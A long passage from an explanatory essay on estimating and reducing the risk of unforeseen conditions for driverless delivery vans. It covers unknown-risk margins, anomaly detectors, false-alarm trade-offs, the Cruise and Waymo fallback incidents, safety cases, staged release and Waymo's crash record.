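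On its fourth trip under the ice, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 km in and was damaged, but it got out. The planners had assumed a fairly flat seabed, but on that mission the submarine found a ridge about 300 metres high. Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had carried a 58% chance of losing the vehicle. The team added this to the model and estimated a 5% risk of loss for each of two further missions, or 9% for both together. The director approved them, and Autosub3 returned from both. It covered 510 km under the ice over the whole campaign.

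The estimate of 9% looks too low. The updated model gave the probability of surviving x kilometres as:

S(x) = e^(−(x / 3055)^0.5716)

Dividing S(100) by S(48) gives a risk of 4.7% per mission and 9% for two, which matches the published figures. But this calculation counts the 48 km under observation as part of the 100 km, and the plan was to travel about 100 km under the ice after the observed stretch. Using S(148) instead of S(100) gives about 8% per mission and 15% for both.

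The vehicle's safe return is weak evidence about either estimate, since a vehicle with a 20% risk of loss would return four times out of five and one with a 50% risk would return half the time. The calculation was more useful for planning, because the team used it to change the plan, deciding which faults to fix and when to keep watch.

The method covers some unforeseen causes well, because faults are recorded whether or not anyone predicted them. But it can't include faults that occur only in the new environment. For example, a record from open water contained no collisions with an ice shelf. Similarly, if vans moved from a flat city to a hilly one, their earlier record would not include faults that only hills cause.

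For the example fleet, experts could judge how likely each of the 60 conditions seen exactly once was to cause a serious injury. Their judgments would replace the assumed chance of one in 1,000. If the experts' averages differed by a factor of 30, centred on that value, the estimate of two crashes a year would range from about 0.4 to 11.

### From rockets to software that learns

None of the systems behind the margin ratios used a trained neural network to drive itself. The closest match in the guidelines is "new technology", but a city street changes more than a launch pad does, which suggests a higher ratio. A lower ratio might also be justified, because a fleet can record thousands of near misses for every injury, while rocket engineers often learned about a fault by losing the rocket. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and no driverless fleet has both the long operating record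 and the full risk analysis that the guidelines call for in a comparison.

The condition for dropping the margin is especially hard to translate to the vans. They would complete 125 trips within hours, but 125 rocket launches at the long-run failure rate of 7% include about nine failures. At its target rate, the fleet would take 90 million miles, or nine years, to have nine serious-injury crashes. Even that record might not be enough, because the software is updated monthly and no version lasts nearly so long. The foam change on the Shuttle nearly doubled the vehicle's risk after more than 15 years of flights, so a long record on old software does not justify a ratio of 0 for the new version. An update that changes how the vans perceive or predict traffic should restore at least part of the margin.

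Wishful thinking may also lead developers to choose too low a ratio. Few would describe their own management as hierarchical and more concerned with schedule than safety, yet that description raises the ratio from 2 to 4. An outside assessor should choose the ratio, and should do so before seeing the estimate of known risk.

Some managers distrust such numbers. John Honeycutt, who chaired the management team for NASA's Artemis II flight around the Moon, said of estimates for losing a crew or mission, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality" (Wattles, *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, CNN, March 2026). The rocket had flown once, and he declined to give a figure. NASA still teaches managers the idea behind the margin, that unknown and underappreciated risks may add to the total risk (*Understanding Risk*, 2024).

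In *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, a paper on offshore robots that use machine learning, Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen consider unknown events the most dangerous because engineers can act to prevent known ones. They want risk assessments to address unknown events, but they also cite an earlier classification in which events unknown to everyone can have negligible probabilities. That may be true of any single event, but the combined probability of all such events need not be negligible, as in the example of the fleet with 100,000 rare types of surprise.

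Benjamin and colleagues argue that leaving out the margin is itself an estimate, because it assumes that the missed risk is small compared with the known risk. Their data make that a poor assumption for a new system, even if the data do not establish whether the right ratio for a driverless van is 2 or 9. The exact value may not affect the decision. With 0.6 crashes a year from known causes, the example fleet meets its target only if the margin ratio is below 0.67, but the lowest ratio in the guidelines for any new system is about 1.

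## Design the system to detect and survive unplanned conditions

The example fleet cannot meet its target with any margin that the guidelines suggest for a new system, so its engineers have to reduce the harm from unlisted conditions. They can do some of this without knowing what the conditions are. A van needs to detect that a situation is unfamiliar or outside its ODD, choose a response, slow down or stop, and call a person if it cannot continue. Its *fallback* is what it does when it cannot continue safely.

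At 25 mph, the van travels 11 metres every second while the system detects a problem and decides how to respond. If that takes 0.8 seconds and the van then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 25 metres to stop, compared with 11 metres from 15 mph. A detector that needs ten seconds of data before it can raise an alarm could still help with worn brakes or a gradual change in the weather, but not with a person stepping out from behind a truck, because the van would travel 110 metres before the alarm.

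The van can easily detect that it has left the ODD when the ODD sets a numerical limit that a sensor can check, as it does for rain. An unlisted condition has no such limit, so engineers look for more general signs that something is wrong.

### Signs that a situation is unfamiliar

One sign of an unplanned condition is distance from the training data. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and similar images produce similar lists. A detector measures how far a new list is from those of the training images and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. This works best on objects that look unlike anything in the training data. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe objects that belong to no known class but resemble one so closely that the classifier accepts them with high confidence.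 They found this failure in many detectors that compare a single score with a threshold, and found that stronger image encoders could make it worse. A pickup being towed at an angle could be such a case, because it looks much like any other pickup.

Engineers can also train several models for the same task and compare their outputs. The models tend to agree on familiar scenes and disagree on unfamiliar ones. But the models usually share training data, so they can make the same mistake. If every vehicle in the data pointed the way it was travelling, five models could all predict the same wrong path for the pickup.

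Checking whether motion matches physical expectations doesn't depend on what an object looks like. The software predicts how the van should move, given its steering and braking, and compares the prediction with the measured motion. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Rapid Model Recovery* (2018) uses a divergence between predicted and measured behavior to detect that a system has changed, then corrects the existing equations with as few changes as possible. Engineers can apply the same check to other road users, as in the earlier alert for towed vehicles that don't point the way they travel.

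A vision-language model can answer questions about a scene, such as whether anything in it looks dangerous. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on driving hazards that fall outside the labelled classes, suggests that models trained on internet-scale data may recognise such hazards with little extra training. Speed is one obstacle, since the large model used to train SCOUT took over a minute per scene. A van could consult a model that slow only after stopping.

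Each signal misses some cases, which is a reason to combine them. In *Beyond a Single Signal*, Ray (2026) merged eight signals from one neural network. The combination separated abnormal inputs from normal ones better than 12 other methods for 11 of 12 types of anomaly, but none of the four data sets came from real driving. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that driving researchers have examined a fairly narrow range of detectors under limited conditions. The best combination for a van is therefore unclear.

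A van can also handle an unfamiliar scene safely and fail in a familiar one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not directly predict whether a vehicle's object detector will miss a pedestrian, which can happen without warning. Their method is designed to predict such misses. A good monitor would stay silent when the van steers correctly around a fallen statue and raise an alarm when the object detector misses an ordinary pedestrian.

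### Most alarms are false

The earlier missing-mass estimate was that the vans meet unseen categories 2,000 times in a year's 10 million miles. Suppose a detector catches 80% of these encounters and raises a false alarm once per 1,000 ordinary miles. In a year it raises 1,600 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is real. The detector is right about 99.9% of ordinary miles, but unseen categories are so rare that even this small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

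Lowering the alarm threshold catches more of the real conditions and stops more vans for nothing. The engineers can compare the two effects in one sum:

risk = unseen encounters × share missed × harm per missed encounter + unnecessary stops × harm per stop

The table keeps the assumption that one missed encounter in 1,000 causes a serious-injury crash, and adds another invented figure, one such crash per 200,000 unnecessary stops:

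| Alarm threshold | Share missed | False alarms a year | Crashes from missed conditions | Crashes from unnecessary stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| High | 50% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 20% | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Low | 10% | 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Very low | 5% | 500,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The most sensitive setting is worse than having no detector. The medium setting is best, but it still leaves a total of 1.05 crashes a year, including 0.6 from listed causes, just above the target of one.

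The result depends heavily on how gently the vans stop. The figure of one in 200,000 assumes that a van slows gradually and pulls in at the kerb. In the earlier example of sudden braking, one episode in 100 caused a serious injury. At that rate, even 1,000 false alarms would cause ten crashes a year. The vans can also respond in stages. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph is less disruptive than stopping, so the software can slow a van at a low threshold and stop it only when the evidence is stronger.

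The share the detector misses is the hardest number to measure, because engineers can't test it on conditions nobody has thought of. They can instead use the 60 categories that the vans have seen exactly once, removing each from the detector's training data and checking whether the detector flags it. If it flags 48 of the 60, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 89%. The missed encounters would then cause between 0.2 and 0.6 crashes a year. This range assumes that missed conditions are no more dangerous than detected ones, which is doubtful because the driving software and the detector can both misclassify a condition that resembles a familiar one.

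### Changed dynamics behind normal readings

Some changes affect the relationship between readings but leave each reading looking ordinary. Suppose a fault makes a van turn half a second after each steering command. Over several minutes, the commands and the turns can each cover the same range of values as before, so a detector that checks whether each reading looks unusual may miss the fault.

*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, ICLR 2026) argues that unknown unknowns take this form, and defines one as a change in a system's dynamics that leaves the distribution of its data the same. This definition is much narrower than the usual one. It excludes a tornado in front of the camera, because the images would differ from the training data. But it can include faults that engineers know well, such as a jammed control surface on an aircraft, if the training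 data contain no examples. In Madala and Do's terms, such a fault is unknown to the model but not to the engineers.

They built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain ordinary anomalies but none of these changes, while the test data contain both. Their own detector, SPIE-AD, works in four steps:

1. Cut recordings of normal operation into short windows, and fit a small set of equations to each.
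2. Measure how closely the coefficients of these equations agree from one window to another.
3. Use further normal windows to set a range that should include a chosen share of them, such as 99%.
4. Fit equations to each new window during operation, and raise an alarm if the agreement falls outside the range.

Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, an online summary of the paper, gives scores for six of the eight benchmarks. They are F1 scores, here out of 100:

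| Benchmark | Data | SPIE-AD | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAVEMA | Simulated drone | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| UAVSimG | Simulated drone | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| F8Stuck | Simulated aircraft | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| AIDCartridge | Simulated insulin delivery | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Medtronic | Real blockages in a drug-delivery tube | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy | Real brain recordings of seizures | 69.0 | 33.1 |

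SPIE-AD did best on all eight benchmarks and on six other real-world data sets. But its scores were much lower on real recordings than in simulation, and none of the eight benchmarks involves a road vehicle. It also must fit equations to the signals, which is plausible for a van's brakes and steering but hard to imagine for a street full of pedestrians. Paper Notes adds that it misses some events and that engineers must tune its settings for each application.

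The paper's criticism of earlier research is at least as useful to an assessor as its new detector. Researchers often use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole abnormal period as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. A detector that raised its alarm after the crash could therefore receive full credit. Some researchers also choose the alarm threshold using the test data. Simple methods with no training matched or beat the learned detectors when both practices were used. Existing detectors did far worse on the new benchmarks when neither was used. An assessor should therefore ask how soon each alarm came, who set the threshold, and which data they used to set it.

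SPIE-AD uses a range that limits false alarms on normal windows but does not limit missed conditions. Even the false-alarm limit can be too loose for a fleet. If 1% of ordinary ten-second windows fall outside the range, the example vans would raise 1.44 million false alarms in their 400,000 hours a year.

A lasting change raises the number further. After a switch to winter tyres, for example, a van could respond differently to its brakes all season, and the detector could treat every trip as abnormal. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending alarms after such a change and retraining the detector on the new conditions. Suspending alarms while a van is in traffic would remove the protection just when conditions had changed. The vans should stay at the depot, or drive more slowly, until the retrained detector is ready.

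### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

The risk sum includes no harm from real conditions that the van detects. If the fallback failed to protect people in one in ten of these encounters, these failures would add 1,600 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.16 crashes a year. A fallback can also injure someone itself.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged the woman, who was beneath it, about 20 feet. The system followed its design, and a technical report that Cruise commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed (Cruise, 2024).

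The first impact may have been unavoidable. The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, and that was also the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph. The report gives this sequence for what followed:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lidar has only her raised leg in view, and the software wrongly records a side impact |
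| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others, and the software orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

If the software had correctly identified the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. Instead, it identified a side impact and chose an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven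 on without investigating.

Pulling over is normally sensible, since a car stopped in traffic is a danger. But the decision to pull over relied on the same tracking data that had just failed, so one error caused both the wrong diagnosis and the wrong response. A simpler check, which compared the rotation of the wheels, finally stopped the car. It did not require the software to recognise a person, but it took four seconds of dragging to trigger.

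Cruise also had a five-level scale for faults, which ranked cars by how much driving ability a malfunction had left them. In order of increasing severity, a car would finish its shift as normal, return to the depot under tighter limits, pull over, slow to a stop away from junctions, or stop quickly in its own lane. A working car that had misinterpreted a collision was not rated as faulty until it detected a mismatch between its wheels.

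To decide whether a vehicle should move after a collision, engineers can compare the harm from the two possible errors. Suppose a van that stays where it is has a one-in-5,000 chance of causing another serious-injury crash, while one that moves with a person underneath is certain to injure them. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the van is below one in 5,000. Software that has just lost track of an object in front of the van cannot establish that the chance is that low. The default after any contact should therefore be to stay still until a person has checked.

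All cars with the same software would make the same mistake in the same situation. According to NHTSA, the recall that followed affected 950 vehicles.

### When every vehicle asks for help at once

A fallback can work for one vehicle and still fail when a whole fleet uses it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on major streets. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) described videos of several of them stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

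Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The risk was underappreciated, since Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights but not for so many at once.

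Waymo did not publish the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but an invented example shows how quickly such a queue forms. Suppose the example fleet has 100 vans on the road and each normally needs help once in 50 hours, which makes two requests an hour. Two remote workers who spend two minutes on each request can answer 60 an hour, so they seem to have ample time.

In a power cut, each moving van reaches 20 dark junctions an hour and requests confirmation at one in four, so all 100 vans would make 500 requests an hour. The staff can answer 60. Waiting vans make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 12 vans are still moving. The other 88 wait at junctions for an average of 88 minutes. Doubling the staff would still leave 76 vans waiting. If the vans requested confirmation at only one junction in 50, they would make 40 requests an hour, which two workers could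 handle.

As a remedy, Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This also removes a check by remote workers, so the company needs evidence that the check was rarely necessary. Waymo could find some in its records of past requests to them. If the workers had agreed with the cars' choice in all of 300 requests, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of about one wrong choice in 100, at 95% confidence.

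The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios, although Waymo's account does not mention this. If a car relies on a remote worker, the same event that makes it need help may also cut off contact, so its fallback has to work without a connection.

Axios also warns that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews. The harm per stop in the risk sum therefore depends on how many vehicles stop at once. A hundred stops that might each be nearly harmless if spread over a year can close a district to ambulances if they happen on the same evening. Engineers should calculate separately what happens if an event such as a power cut, a network failure or a faulty map update stops every van within ten minutes. They can then limit the number of vans in each district and choose parking places away from fire stations. They can also let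 one worker's answer apply to all vans that face the same condition, which clears the queue but repeats any mistake across the fleet.

### Protective rules for events nobody specified

A list of shared causes is as likely to be incomplete as any other list of hazards. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving machines general rules that apply whatever the event, such as "when sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers separately define which sensor readings count as danger or as not understood, and what each response means for a given machine. Slowing down might mean a lower speed for a car on a highway and an immediate stop for a delivery vehicle in a factory.

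Several of their other proposals also don't require the machine to identify the cause. A machine should detect when an action has failed and try something else. A factory vehicle could nudge an unknown object to find out whether it is an empty box. Bystanders and control centres should be able to intervene even if the machine has not asked for help. A car can also copy others. If its own lane is empty while the next one holds a long queue, the lane is probably blocked and the car should join the queue. The paper's main example is the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when motorists who saw the wave turned around and others, who had probably not seen it, turned around in response to them.

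Marron and colleagues also suggest recording an object's properties even if the system cannot classify it. In Tempe, a rule to brake for anything moving into the car's lane would not have depended on classifying the pedestrian correctly, although it would probably have caused more false alarms.

The paper proposes these rules but does not test them on a machine. They were drawn from discussions with scientists and professionals and reviewed after a student workshop. The rules can conflict. Slowing down would have been the wrong response to the tsunami, and Cruise's rule of getting out of traffic was itself a general protective rule. Copying other vehicles is risky when they run the same software, because one van's mistake could spread to the rest.

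Slowing down is the best first response in most traffic. At 15 mph a van has 64% less kinetic energy than at 25 mph, and the software has more time to collect evidence before the van has to swerve, pull over or turn back. Those manoeuvres can create new dangers, so they require stronger evidence than slowing down does.

The example fleet's engineers could test such rules by having an outside team stage 50 conditions on a closed track without telling the developers what they are. If the vans responded safely to all 50, the engineers could be 95% confident that the rules fail in fewer than about 6% of the conditions this team would think of. The team should include tow-truck drivers and paramedics, who would probably think of different conditions.

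## Release in stages and estimate risk from the operating record

The example fleet's engineers now have a list of hazards, test results, an allowance for hazards they missed, and vans that slow down when a situation looks unfamiliar. None of this proves that the vans meet their target of one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles. The company still has to decide whether to put them on the road, how many to start with, and what evidence would make it withdraw them.

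### The argument for release

Developers set out their reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes it as a formal way for a company to explain how it reached that conclusion. The main claim might be "the vans pose no unreasonable risk on city streets with limits up to 45 mph". Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can check, such as a test report.

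UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products published in 2020, adds measurements that continue after release. Its *safety performance indicators* each belong to a claim in the safety case, so a bad reading shows which part of the argument is in doubt. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, explain that the indicators cover early warnings such as near misses as well as actual harm. For the vans, they might include:

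| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Reading that starts a review |
|---|---|---|
| The vans seldom brake hard for no reason | Episodes per month | 14 or more |
| Few conditions remain unseen | Categories seen exactly once in a 300,000-mile sample | More than 75 |
| Towed vehicles point the way they travel | Vehicles that do not | Any |

At the permitted rate of one episode per 100,000 miles, the fleet would brake hard for no reason about eight times a month. The count would reach 14 by chance in fewer than one month in 20. If a software update doubled the rate, the count would reach 14 in about three months out of four. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to reveal a change that quickly. If the vans started at their target rate of one a year, a doubling could go unnoticed for years.

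### What Waymo checks

Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to decide when a vehicle is ready, and Waymo offers its own method as a model. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that the company applies to each release. Some concern how the cars drive, including their predicted crash rate and their behaviour around pedestrians. Others concern supporting work, such as hazard analysis, cybersecurity and the handling of known bugs.

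The criterion most relevant to unknown hazards deals with scenarios that could cause severe injuries. Reviewers check whether the tests cover the foreseeable scenarios and how the cars perform in them. They also judge how far the company has reduced the number of unknown scenarios, for example from the rate at which it discovers new ones. Like the number of categories seen exactly once, this rate should fall as fewer unknown scenarios remain. But it also falls if people search less, so reviewers should check how much searching produced each figure.

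The guidelines give no numerical limits. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and that nobody can yet add up risks from very different sources. Waymo's safety board therefore makes an overall judgement using targets it approves before each review. Fixing the targets early prevents the company from adjusting them to suit the results, but outsiders cannot see the targets or the results.

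A criterion can also fail to prevent the problem it addresses. One of Waymo's twelve criteria covers improper stops and stranded cars, and accounts for fleet size. Seven months after Waymo published it, the San Francisco power cut left the company's cars waiting at junctions.

### The UN regulation

Regulators have adopted the same kind of argument. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They consist of a UN regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a parallel technical regulation for countries with different systems, such as the US.

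In early December 2026, draft UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the technical regulation sets no single performance figure. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must fit a data recorder, report critical and significant occurrences, and show that their simulations and track tests are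 credible.

This approach suits unlisted conditions, since no fixed test can include them. The manufacturer has to argue in advance that the risk from these conditions is reasonable, and that argument is then checked against its reports from the road. The result depends on the threshold for a serious problem. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering association SAE proposes that a performance issue should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. A condition that has appeared only once provides very little evidence for such an analysis. The single towing episode in Phoenix was compatible with a very wide range of rates, and a company could cite the low end of such a range as a reason to wait.

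According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the drafters have already listed changes to consider, including improvements to in-service reporting and the safety case requirements, and rules for remote assistance, which the first version does not address.

### Releasing a vehicle before its safety is certain

Koopman and Wagner start from a circular problem. Only large-scale operation can show with confidence that a car is safe enough, but a developer needs that confidence to justify large-scale operation. They imagine a developer that simulates 10 billion miles using 100 million miles of recordings, then drives 10 million test miles without an incident. Suppose 100 kinds of event each occur once per 100 million miles. On average, 37 of them would be missing from the recordings and 90 from the road test. Together, the 37 kinds missing from the recordings would still cause an event once every 2.7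 million miles.

Under a proposed approach called *positive trust balance*, a developer may release a system on a reasonable expectation of safety instead of proof. The developer must test as much as is practicable, follow sound engineering practice, learn from operation and maintain a strong safety culture. Its best estimate of the risk must already be acceptable, although the uncertainty range may include unacceptable values. After release, it must investigate near misses and correct their causes without waiting for crashes to accumulate.

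This approach reflects the limits of what testing can prove, but it exposes other road users to the remaining uncertainty. It also depends on safety culture, which is easy to claim but hard to measure. Koopman and Wagner anticipate one abuse of the approach and rule out using the promise of later bug fixes to justify lower standards at release.

A common argument for early release assumes that developers know exactly how safe their cars are when they release them, but that safety is uncertain. A RAND study made this assumption when it found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

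Releasing the software in stages limits the harm if the risk estimate is wrong. With the margin for missed risks, the vans' estimated rate was three serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles. If that is correct, a first stage of 1 million miles would average 0.3 such crashes, compared with three in a full year. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo can control exposure by excluding new conditions such as denser fog, introducing the software to the fleet gradually, capping total mileage, and dividing that mileage among cities according to how well it understands each one.

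Governments can also limit exposure by capping the number of vehicles, but a cap can still allow a lot of driving. Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law, describes a scheme that allows 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. If each vehicle drove 100,000 miles a year, as the example vans do, a full year's registrations of one type could cover 150 million miles annually.

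*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping", for choosing the length of each stage. The method calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance of completing the next stage without a failure. Each failure-free stage strengthens the evidence, so the next one can be longer.

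Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the vans have no fault that could cause a serious-injury crash, and have no view about the crash rate if such a fault exists. If each stage covers as many miles as all the failure-free driving before it, the chance of completing it without a crash from such a fault is at least 97%, whatever the rate. Starting from 1 million supervised miles, the fleet would reach 32 million miles in five stages. If the engineers were initially 50% confident, the lower limit would be 83%, so they should choose shorter stages.

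### What 20 million miles would show

The operating record also gives a direct estimate. The 95% upper limit is the crash rate at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of doing as well as this one did. With no crashes, it is 3.0 divided by the distance, as in the zero-failure formula. With one crash the numerator is 4.74, and with two it is 6.30. For the example fleet, the upper limits per 10 million miles are:

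| Miles driven | No crashes | One crash | Two crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 20 million | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 30 million | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

After two years and 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is still above the target of one per 10 million miles. Vans with a crash rate exactly at the target would have a 14% chance of the same record. One crash in those 20 million miles would give a best estimate of 0.5 per 10 million miles, half the target, but an upper limit of 2.4.

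A crash-free record would nevertheless contradict the earlier estimate of three crashes a year, because vans with that rate would have only a 0.25% chance of driving 20 million miles without a crash. If the listed causes contribute 0.6 crashes a year, an upper limit of 1.5 on the yearly total leaves at most 0.9 for missed causes. The margin ratio would then be at most 1.5 instead of 4.

### Starting from beliefs the engineers can defend

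The upper limit does not reflect anything the engineers knew before the vans began driving. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible crash rate. Nobody can justify such a detailed belief, and when the data contain few or no crashes, the details can strongly affect the result.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the calculation that gave 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. It has three steps:

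1. State only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the vans meet an engineering goal of one crash per billion miles.
2. Of all the detailed beliefs that fit this statement, choose the one that will give the least confidence in the target after the driving.
3. Update that belief with the record.

For a record without crashes, the worst belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at the engineering goal and the other 10% just above the target. Spreading the 10% over much higher rates would be less pessimistic, because crash-free driving would quickly make those rates implausible. The confidence that the vans meet their target is then:

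confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Here θ is the initial confidence, ε the engineering goal, p the target and n the distance. After 20 million crash-free miles, pn is 2 and εn is 0.02, so an initial confidence of 90% rises to 98.5%, 50% to 88%, and 10% to 45%. The engineers could therefore claim 95% confidence only if they had started with strong evidence.

A single crash greatly increases the mileage needed to reach the same confidence. After a crash, the worst belief is that vans meeting the goal would almost never crash, so the crash is strong evidence that these vans don't meet it. Zhao and colleagues allow crash rates as low as one per 10^15 miles. On that assumption, raising confidence that the vans meet the goal from 90% to 95% would take about 190 million miles with one crash, compared with 7.5 million miles without one.

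Such a low rate isn't credible for serious-injury crashes, because other drivers will sometimes hit a van. If the engineers can show that no van could do better than one crash per billion miles, the requirement falls to about 54 million miles. Evidence about the best achievable rate is therefore worth collecting before the first crash, so that nobody can suspect the company of choosing the figure to excuse that crash.

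Zhao and colleagues show that a belief chosen to be pessimistic about one measure, such as confidence that the system meets a target, can be too optimistic about another, such as the expected crash rate.

The method removes hidden assumptions from the calculation, but it cannot supply the initial confidence. Nolte and colleagues note that rigorous engineering traditionally provides a strong starting belief, which testing then confirms or refutes. They argue that unpredictable surroundings weaken this belief for any automated vehicle, with or without machine learning.

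### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published rates and percentages imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected:

| Area | Million miles | Serious-injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's 95% upper limit per 10 million miles | Human rate per 10 million miles |
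|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 33 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| **All** | **271.3** | **3** | **58** | **0.3** | **2.1** |

The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with only three crashes. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Waymo's overall rate would also easily meet the example fleet's target.

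Less severe outcomes provide much more data. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, which implies about 180 such crashes instead of 1,020. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this group includes those in which another driver hit the back of its car.

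### Criticisms of the comparison

Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from reports required by NHTSA and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic, but the mileage figures still come from the company.

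Only part of the record has been peer reviewed. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in Traffic Injury Prevention that compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, by crash type, over 56.7 million miles. Waymo uses the same methods for its later results, but almost four-fifths of its mileage now falls outside that study.

Another criticism is that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The benchmark partly accounts for this by including only human driving in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. It does not adjust for time of day, although late-night driving has a higher crash rate. The comparison is therefore biased against Waymo if its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than human drivers do, and in its favour if they do a smaller share.

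The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo defends this because the comparison measures how its cars affect road safety as it is now, but passengers might prefer a comparison with a sober driver in a modern car. Waymo's work with the reinsurer Swiss Re accounts for the age of the car. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but these figures don't isolate the effect of drunk driving.

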